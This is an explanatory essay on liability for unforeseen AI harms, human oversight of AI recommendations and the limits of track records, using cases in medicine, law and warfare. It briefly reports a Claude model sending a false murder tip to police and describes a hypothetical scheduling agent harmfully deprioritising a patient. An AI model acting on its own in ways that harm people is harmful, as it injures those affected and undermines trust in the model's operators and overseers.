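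The less often a system can be allowed to fail, the more cases it takes to show that it is safe enough. If a system has handled *n* independent cases without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 / *n*. After a thousand cases without a disaster, the disaster rate is probably below 0.3%. That may be enough for a tool that sorts post. Showing that a system causes a disaster less than once in a million decisions would take about three million decisions without one.

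People also have limits that make their hidden flaws less dangerous. A clerk who misunderstands an instruction can spoil only so many files in a day, and other clerks may have understood it correctly, whereas copies of one program all make the same mistake. People can also guess what a colleague will refuse to do, because they share many unwritten rules. This guess is sometimes wrong, as in cases of fraud, but it would have been right about the false murder tip.

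A good record can also mislead, because it tempts reviewers to stop checking and may hide warnings. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake after a weekend drill. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake, and ten months later one of those systems did.

Above all, a track record covers only one version of a system under one set of conditions. Knight's router had been trading every day for years, but nobody could tell from that record how a function it had not used since 2003 would behave. A hospital that switches to a new AI model every few months has the same difficulty, because it may never see enough patients with any one version to learn about that version's rare mistakes.

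## Who is liable for harm that nobody foresaw

If a rare mistake by a hospital's AI system kills a patient, the family may want to sue. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly gives a critically ill heart patient a lower priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The company that developed the agent did not intend the mistake and may be unable to explain it even afterwards.

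The family could try to show *negligence*, meaning that the developer was careless. They might also be able to use *strict liability*, under which a company can owe compensation however careful it was. Foreseeability matters more in negligence, because nobody can take care to avoid a danger they have no reason to expect.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

American courts can consider foreseeability at three points in a negligence case. A judge decides whether the defendant had a *duty* to take care to protect people like the injured person, and if not, the case ends. Otherwise a jury usually decides whether there was a *breach*, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and whether the carelessness was a *proximate cause* of the injury, meaning that the two were closely enough connected.

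Judges have long disagreed about whether foreseeability is part of duty or of proximate cause. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railway guard accidentally knocked down a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have predicted that the guard's act would endanger her. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone has a duty to take care and that a jury should consider foreseeability as part of proximate cause. Arizona and Wisconsin have since removed foreseeability from the question of duty, but most states have not.

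For breach, the jury compares the likelihood and seriousness of the foreseeable harms with the precautions available. Judge Learned Hand put this comparison into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L.

Here B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of a loss that the precaution would have prevented.

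### How the description changes the answer

Suppose the developer of the scheduling agent could have run extra tests for $200,000, and a death counts as a loss of $10 million. The chance of this exact mistake with this patient may have been one in a million, which makes the expected loss, P × L, only $10. But the tests might also have caught many other fatal scheduling mistakes, with a combined probability of 5%. P × L is then $500,000, which is more than the tests would have cost, so the developer was careless to skip them.

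Courts generally use the broader description when they consider breach. Abungu repeats legal scholar Jonathan Cardi's example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

Proximate cause depends more on what actually happened. The injury must be of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk, and a claim can fail if the chain of events was too unexpected. But courts have accepted some unlikely chains. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track into a second collision, which injured a passenger. The court held that this injury was foreseeable.

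The choice of description matters more with AI agents, because people value them partly for finding unexpected solutions, and a developer could say that almost any harmful plan was unexpected. Hardly anyone would have predicted that a Claude model would send a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, but it was predictable that a model free to submit forms on real websites might send somebody false information. If the police had arrested and injured an innocent person because of the tip, the choice between these descriptions could have decided a lawsuit.

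Two legal scholars whom Abungu discusses favour the broader description. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm surprised them. Maarten Herbosch also thinks a foreseeable category of harm is enough, and concludes that negligence law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul.

A description of the harm can also be too broad. "An AI system might do something harmful" covers every possible accident, so if a court accepted it, every accident would count as foreseeable. A more useful description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. "The agent might delay urgent surgery", for example, would have given the developer a reason to test the agent on critical patients, or to require a nurse's approval before it moved one down the list.

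### Design choices as a ground for liability

Abungu argues that AI is opaque because of what developers choose to leave out when they define a problem. Many scholars instead treat opacity as a fact of nature that makes it hard to blame anyone. In an example Abungu borrows from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues, an engineer defines a coffee machine as something that turns water and beans into coffee, which leaves out where the beans come from. AI developers similarly define their task as getting the most accurate output, and leave out whether anyone can follow how the system gets there. They also choose to give a system a goal and let it find its own methods. On this view, unpredictability should not excuse a developer from liability if the developer accepted it in exchange for better performance.

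Abungu would therefore make it easier for injured people to establish a duty. Some states, such as Oregon, already presume at this stage that the harm was foreseeable, and Abungu would leave their law unchanged. Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty but let courts set it aside for reasons of public policy. Abungu would allow this only in extraordinary cases, such as a serious threat to national security.

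Abungu's rule would change the law most in states such as New York, where judges look closely at the facts of each case before recognising a duty. Without the rule, the developer in the hospital case could argue there that the mistake came from an unpredictable interaction between its software and the hospital's data. If the judge agreed, the family would lose before a jury had considered how well the developer tested the agent. Under the rule, a developer would have a duty covering any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of its autonomous agent. (*Misalignment* means that a system's behaviour conflicts with what people intended.) The family would still have to prove breach and proximate cause.

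Critics could reply that nobody knows how to build a transparent system that does everything a large language model does, so developers don't always have a workable alternative to an opaque one. For some products, this weakens Abungu's argument, but the developer still chose to sell an opaque system for a particular job and decided what it could do without approval. Abungu also rejects the defence that every company builds AI this way, because American courts have held that an industry's customs can be careless.

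### What a developer could have found out

Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, focuses more on who has the information. Ordinary users can't predict harmful AI behaviour, partly because they expect a system that talks like a person to reason like one. Developers could discover much more through testing but have little incentive to do so. If liability depends on what a company knew, thorough testing may even create evidence against it.

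Rane would reverse this incentive by having courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously harm someone. A company could overcome these presumptions with published studies of the system's behaviour, independent tests, and data and code that outsiders can check. Rane also suggests questions for courts to ask, including:

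- Did the developer test for problems that AI researchers already know about?
- Did the tests include a representative sample of real uses?
- Did anyone remove embarrassing results?
- Who supplied the test data, and can outsiders see it?
- Could unpredictable behaviour cause serious harm in this use?
- Can a person override an unreasonable decision?

Whether the tests were representative might decide the hospital case. A developer that had tested the agent only on routine operations could hardly claim that a mistake with an emergency patient was impossible to discover.

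Rane's presumption against using AI in dangerous settings is harder to defend. Human schedulers also make fatal mistakes, so keeping the agent out of the hospital could cause more deaths than using it. Rane also claims, incorrectly, that the leading AI companies publish no tests of how their models could go wrong. Anthropic, for example, has published reports on Claude's unintended actions, although a company's own report is weaker evidence than an independent test.

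### Whether liability would deter useful systems

Suppose scheduling delays used to kill ten patients a year at a hospital, and the agent reduces this to four. If the developer has to pay for all four deaths but earns nothing for the six lives saved, it may decide not to sell the agent. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating make a related argument that negligence law without a test of foreseeability asks too much of people and is unlikely to make them more careful, since nobody can guard against a specific danger they can't foresee.

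Abungu replies that owing a duty does not make a developer liable. The developer could still win by showing that it took reasonable care, so it would not automatically pay for the four deaths. The prospect of a lawsuit could also encourage general precautions, such as using more transparent models. A developer that can't predict a particular mistake may still know that its system sometimes makes unexpected ones. It can then limit what the system may do alone.

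These replies answer the charge of unfairness better than the worry about deterrence. Even a developer that wins in court has to pay lawyers, and sending more cases to juries will increase those costs. Abungu doesn't estimate how many useful products this would prevent. The developer could recover some of the cost by charging hospitals more for an agent that saves lives.

### American rulings so far

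American courts have begun to hear cases about harm involving AI, but the best-known ones have not settled how unpredictable a machine must be for its maker to avoid liability. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal 2019 crash in Florida involving a car that was using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in. Rane writes that the jury found this unconvincing, but in August 2025 the jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one third to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict is a poor guide to cases in which a machine does something surprising, because the claims were about a defective product and a driver who stops watching the road is easy to foresee.

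In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the main claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. Abungu cites the case as a sign that courts are becoming more open to treating AI as a product. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the company should have foreseen the death.

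### Strict liability in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. An older AI system can also come under the new rules if an update or its own continued learning changes it substantially.

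An injured person has to prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In the hospital case, the family would therefore argue about how safe the agent was rather than how carefully the company built it.

A family could rarely prove what went wrong inside an AI system, so the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even when the company cooperates, the family only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

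Foreseeability still matters under the *development-risk defence*, which lets a company escape liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. A company that can still update its software after the sale remains in control of it, so it has to keep up with new research.

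As with negligence, the defence depends on how broadly the harm is described. Perhaps no test could have revealed that the agent would misplace this particular patient, but researchers already knew that such agents sometimes make mistakes with unusual cases. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the same law as it stood before publication, supports the broader description. It says that a manufacturer should remain liable for harmful behaviour if it designed a product with the ability to "develop unexpected behaviour". However, a preamble only guides interpretation, and no court has yet applied the new defence to an AI system. Member states may also keep existing laws that deny companies this defence, or introduce new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies them.

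The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. If a bank's software wrongly refused someone a loan, that person would need another legal basis for a claim. The heart patient's family would also need one to sue the hospital for using the agent carelessly, because a hospital that only uses a product is not its manufacturer.

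A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with fault-based claims like these. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that courts could have demanded evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that the provider's fault caused the harm. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). The withdrawal became official in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

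Politicians are still arguing about who should be liable for harm caused by AI. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act. But that law mainly sets safety requirements for companies, whereas liability rules determine who compensates victims. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended withdrawing its earlier proposal for AI liability rules.

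### The responsibility gap

Courts can decide who pays without settling who is morally to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough. Once a machine changes its own behaviour through learning, its makers and operators may no longer be able to do so, and blaming them would then be unfair. Since blaming the machine makes no sense either, nobody is responsible.

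The philosopher Daniel Tigard rejected this conclusion in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argued that people hold one another responsible in several ways, and that these are flexible enough to deal with new technology. Besides blaming whoever controlled an event, people can demand an explanation or insist that somebody put things right. The heart patient's family could ask the hospital's managers why they let the agent reorder critical patients, even if no manager could have predicted the mistake.

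Abungu's argument about design choices suggests another reply to Matthias. Although nobody chose the fatal mistake, people did choose to build an unpredictable agent and give it control of the operating schedule. If they did this carelessly, they are to blame for taking the risk.

Matthias's argument is more persuasive if those choices were reasonable. Suppose the developer tested the agent thoroughly, the hospital lost fewer patients after adopting it, and no affordable test would have revealed the mistake. Then perhaps nobody is to blame, but the same can be true when a careful surgeon gives a drug to a patient who dies of an unknown allergy. People usually call that bad luck rather than a gap in responsibility. Under strict liability, the family could still receive compensation if a court found that the agent was less safe than the public was entitled to expect.

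## What human reviewers add and what they miss

Rane wants courts to ask, among other questions, whether a person can override an unreasonable decision. Many organisations already have such a person, because they use a common compromise in which the machine recommends and a human decides. To prevent a mistake, the reviewer has to look at the output, notice that it is wrong, have grounds for a different answer, and have the time and authority to act.

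The chances of success at each step multiply. If a reviewer who reaches a step completes it 80% of the time when the machine is wrong, the reviewer stops 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of the machine's mistakes. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes reviewers less likely to complete the early steps. Reviewers also overturn some correct answers, as in the broken-leg example, and these errors must be weighed against the mistakes they stop.

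### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. To compare results from different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

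| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choices between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
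| The same, for creating something, such as a text | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with AI help than without it, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. An organisation that gave its staff an AI adviser could expect better decisions than before, but might have got even better ones from the AI alone.

The results depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. In one set of experiments, people used the same screen and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When it was identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the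 machine. The people identifying birds could recognise many of the AI's mistakes, while those who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for accepting or rejecting its advice.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, so the results provide little evidence about systems in which the machine decides and people advise it. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no detectable difference on average. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be a loss.

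The results varied widely between experiments, and laboratory tasks may not resemble real work. Comparing combinations with the better of the human or the AI alone is also slightly unfair to the combinations, because the higher score may be partly luck. Still, as AI improves, adding a human decision-maker will lower accuracy on more tasks, unless people also get better at using its advice.

A newer trial with doctors fits the pattern. Sánchez's (2026) review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written descriptions of difficult cases. Half could use the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used only six cases and no real patients, and GPT-4 is now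 an old model, but the physicians who could use it mostly failed to benefit from it.

### Noticing that the machine is wrong

A radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, tested what happens when the advice is bad. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a rating presented as the output of a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

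When the supposed AI's suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong.

These figures exaggerate the danger in an ordinary clinic, because a clinic would be unlikely to keep using an AI product that was wrong in 30% of cases, and no patient depended on the answers in the study. AI suggestions can also improve accuracy overall even if some are wrong. If the most experienced radiologists would have rated 75% of the images correctly without help, a right suggestion adds 7 percentage points to their accuracy and a wrong one subtracts 29. The suggestions would then help overall as long as fewer than 7 / (7 + 29), or about 19%, were wrong.

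A missing AI prompt can also mislead a reviewer. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it points to a weakness in relying on people to catch what the AI overlooks, because a reader who sees no prompt may search less carefully.

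Reviewers who look at one case at a time cannot detect some errors. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who dismissed a false alert could not know how many patients the model had missed on other wards, because that required comparing the model's output with outcomes across the hospital.

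### Having grounds to disagree

A reviewer who suspects an error still needs a reason to prefer another answer. If the task is to identify a bird in a photograph, the reviewer may be able to see that reason in the image. But checking a diagnosis can take nearly as much reasoning as reaching one, so a doctor who had time to check it properly would hardly need the machine's help.

Training may not solve this. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice that half of the physicians received on three cases, and this group reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it shows that trained doctors can still be misled, but not whether training made the effect smaller.

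People also follow bad advice from other people. In one comparison, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Apparent blind faith in machines may therefore be partly an ordinary response to advice from a source that seems to know more. A second human reviewer who saw the first one's answer could be misled in the same way.

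### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram in the programme. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading, in which the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings.

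| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. If that figure counts readings, about 88% of the examinations had one reader instead of two. The programme could save this much work at little risk because the software's score put most cancers in the small group that got two readers. In a separate comparison, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found by screening.

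The radiologists still contributed a great deal. About 12% of the women must have had the top score, but an interim analysis found that the programme recalled only 2.2% for further tests. The radiologists therefore cleared most of the examinations that the software rated as riskiest. Without them, the programme would have needed a much stricter cut-off, or needless recalls would have frightened thousands of healthy women.

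The trial and Dratsch's experiment conflict less than they appear to. Dratsch measured the harm done by wrong advice, while MASAI measured the overall effect of a real system that was usually right. Dratsch's readers also saw a finished rating that they could simply adopt. MASAI used the score mainly to decide when to use a second radiologist, and its prompts marked particular spots that a reader could inspect in seconds. Sánchez proposes that AI helps when its output is this quick to check, although no trial has tested that explanation directly.

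MASAI does not overturn the finding of Vaccaro and colleagues either. The trial compared radiologists with and without AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people do better with AI than alone. The trial had no group screened by AI alone. It also did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

Hospitals can also hide the AI's result until the radiologists have formed their own opinions. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Because the AI could not bias the first two readings, its errors were more likely to differ from the radiologists'. This takes more of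 the radiologists' time than the MASAI arrangement.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers can catch the machine's mistakes only while they are good at the task themselves, and relying on the machine may make them worse at the task. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In one randomised trial, this raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

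In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how Polish doctors who had started using such a system performed without it. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before four centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI by the same 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

The study was not randomised, so patients may have differed between the two periods, especially if the centres chose which patients had colonoscopy with AI once it was available. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would last.

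A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
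| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Allowing for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The trial does not rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, or 5 percentage points, compared with 6 points in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Doctors early in their careers might also have improved anyway, which could hide a loss. But the doctors used AI for months, so a dramatic decline would probably have shown up.

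The effect may also depend on when somebody starts using AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies without it than doctors who had trained without AI, although the study covered only six doctors. AI prompts may teach beginners to look for things that experienced doctors already know to look for.

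### Recommendations, blame and authority

A bail study shows that reviewers respond to more than the information a machine gives them. Since 1976, Kentucky has used a points system to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. By early 2011, judges saw whether each defendant was at low, moderate or high risk. In June that year, a new law left the risk scores unchanged but recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

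The economist Alex Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, which ran between 13 and 14 points. Their risk was almost the same, since a single point could depend on whether a defendant had a verified means of support. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that after the law, judges released defendants just below the line without money bail 50% more often, while the rate for those just above it did not change.

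The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, so better prediction cannot explain this. Albright's explanation is that people may blame a judge for a release that ends in a crime, but hardly ever for a needless detention, which nobody can observe. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature. Judges may also have wanted to follow the legislature's wishes, in which case a recommendation from a software company would influence them less.

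Recommendations can also make decisions harsher, as when new recommendations led officials to detain more immigrants. A designer who turns a risk estimate into "release" or "detain" is therefore making part of the decision, including some of the judgement about how much each outcome matters, even if a person signs the order.

Doctors face a similar problem with blame. According to Sánchez, a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a machine's wrong recommendation, or for ignoring a correct one. If hospital managers ask for a written reason only when a doctor disagrees with the machine, agreeing becomes easier.

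An organisation's procedures can also take away reviewers' authority to disagree with an algorithm. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, spent eight months observing an American child-welfare agency that used four algorithms. They concluded that caseworkers have less room to use their own judgement when an agency's procedures rely too heavily on algorithms. A caseworker may notice that a score is wrong for a particular child, but this will not help the child if funding or placement depends on the score.

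### Petrov and Minab

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

Petrov had reasons beyond the satellite data to doubt the warning. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, he distrusted the system because it was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He had only minutes, but he was responsible for deciding what to report.

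On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and attributed the strike to the United States. Iranian officials put the number above 175. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence and helps choose targets and weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

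The causes of the Iran school strike are in dispute. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and that President Trump said in June he did not think the United States was responsible. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials.

Several accounts agree that the data were out of date. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but a fence put up between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as a military target. An analyst had noticed the change in 2019, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the note never reached the people who needed it because the military's systems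 did not share information.

Accounts differ over how much AI contributed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes sources who said the base was probably on a list that people had built up over decades, and who blamed those who maintained it. A simple internet search could have revealed the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that attributes a larger role to the software. In that account, Maven recommended the school as a target, some staff trusted its recommendations too much, and specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site.

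Some staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent data. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, according to American press reports relayed by 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). If both accounts are right, the reviewers believed the software was performing a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

These versions could all be partly true. People let a record go out of date, software passed it on, and other people approved the result. The reviewers in the Minab case also seem to have lacked a source of information independent of the machine's, which Petrov had. If a reviewer and a program consult the same old record, their agreement is no evidence that the record is right.

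It is less clear whether speed was to blame. An hour of independent checking for each of the 1,000 targets would have taken 125 people a full eight-hour day. But the military had probably chosen this target long before, and Albergotti describes a further human review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. So the reviewers may have had time to check the target but seen no reason to.

Neither case settles whether people should have the final say. Petrov is famous because the alarm was false, but an officer with the same habits might one day have dismissed a real attack. Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even. His superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation before launching anything. In the Minab case, nobody outside the military knows how many bad targets reviewers removed that week, or how many errors a slower campaign without Maven would have made. American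 forces killed more than 400 civilians in an Iraqi shelter by mistake in 1991, decades before Maven existed.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

The policy scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human review can do harm even when reviewers try their best. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that most expect people to do tasks that, according to the evidence, they do badly. An agency can then defend a faulty algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person, who had little chance of preventing it, takes the blame instead of the officials who bought the system.

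Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that their form of human review works. The public would then be able to examine the evidence and reject the plan.

One reply is that this burden of proof is one-sided, because agencies rarely have to show that their staff decide well without an algorithm. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI did considerably better than people without it, so an agency that keeps its old procedure because it cannot yet prove that review works may make worse decisions. A reviewer can also be useful without improving average accuracy, for example by listening to a claimant who says that the file contains someone else's criminal record.

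The reply is weaker when an algorithm replaces a decent procedure, or when agencies would not have dared to use it without the promise of human review. Green's demand for evidence is also fairly easy to meet. Airports test their security staff by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans. An agency could likewise add wrong recommendations to its reviewers' queue and stop each one before it affected anybody. If the reviewers caught 41 out of 100, it would no longer be enough for the agency to say that a person checks every decision.

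## Whether some decisions should stay with people even if machines do better

If tests showed that an agency's reviewers made its decisions less accurate overall, the agency would have a good reason to let the machine decide alone. Some would still object because they think certain decisions belong to people, no matter how well a machine makes them.

### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, created ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It relied on simple tricks, and he was troubled that users thought it was intelligent. His *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that computers should never make important decisions, because they lack compassion and wisdom. He accepted that they could produce legal and psychiatric judgements, and that some might even be correct. But he wrote that "they ought not be given such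 tasks", because they would always reach their answers on grounds that no human being should accept (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*).

Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered a hostile review by a leading AI researcher and said he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become. But he argued that a computer learns about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs. For example, a judge who sends a mother to prison was once a child, while a computer has only data about childhood.

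He also worried about how machine decisions affect the people who receive them. He opposed computer psychotherapy even if it "cured" patients, and pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects.

This second argument is partly a prediction, so evidence can count for or against it. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot with one to two million users. Some of them found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Their comfort counts against the idea that machine therapy always feels degrading, but it doesn't show how years of such therapy would change people's view of themselves.

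### Moor's reply

Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign doctor may know little about a village's customs and still be the best person there to treat an infection. Likewise, a computer may be very good at choosing antibiotics even though it will never have an infection.

Moor treats competence as an empirical matter, with the right evidence depending on the kind of decision. Picking winning horses has a clear standard, so a gambler who keeps doing it does not need to give reasons. The standards for grading are fuzzy. Nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, so the professor has to be judged on the reasons for individual grades.

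Moor's example of a computer that could give reasons was MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. It used more than 200 rules and could explain how they led to its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor concluded that a computer might one day justify legal or psychiatric decisions as well as the best human experts.

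Language models make this test harder to apply. MYCIN's explanations listed the rules that produced its answer, whereas a language model can write a persuasive argument for either side of a case. A good argument is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its decision. Human judges' explanations have a similar weakness, since people often can't identify what influenced them.

Moor also rejected three general rules for keeping decisions human:

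- *Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.* People enjoy choosing, and a computer that told them which shoe to put on first would make their lives worse. But if a computer could save many lives by making medical decisions, that would outweigh a doctor's or patient's wish to make them.
- *Computers should never make decisions that people make better.* Some work, such as a long space voyage, is so dull or dangerous that it may be worth accepting slightly worse decisions to spare people from it.
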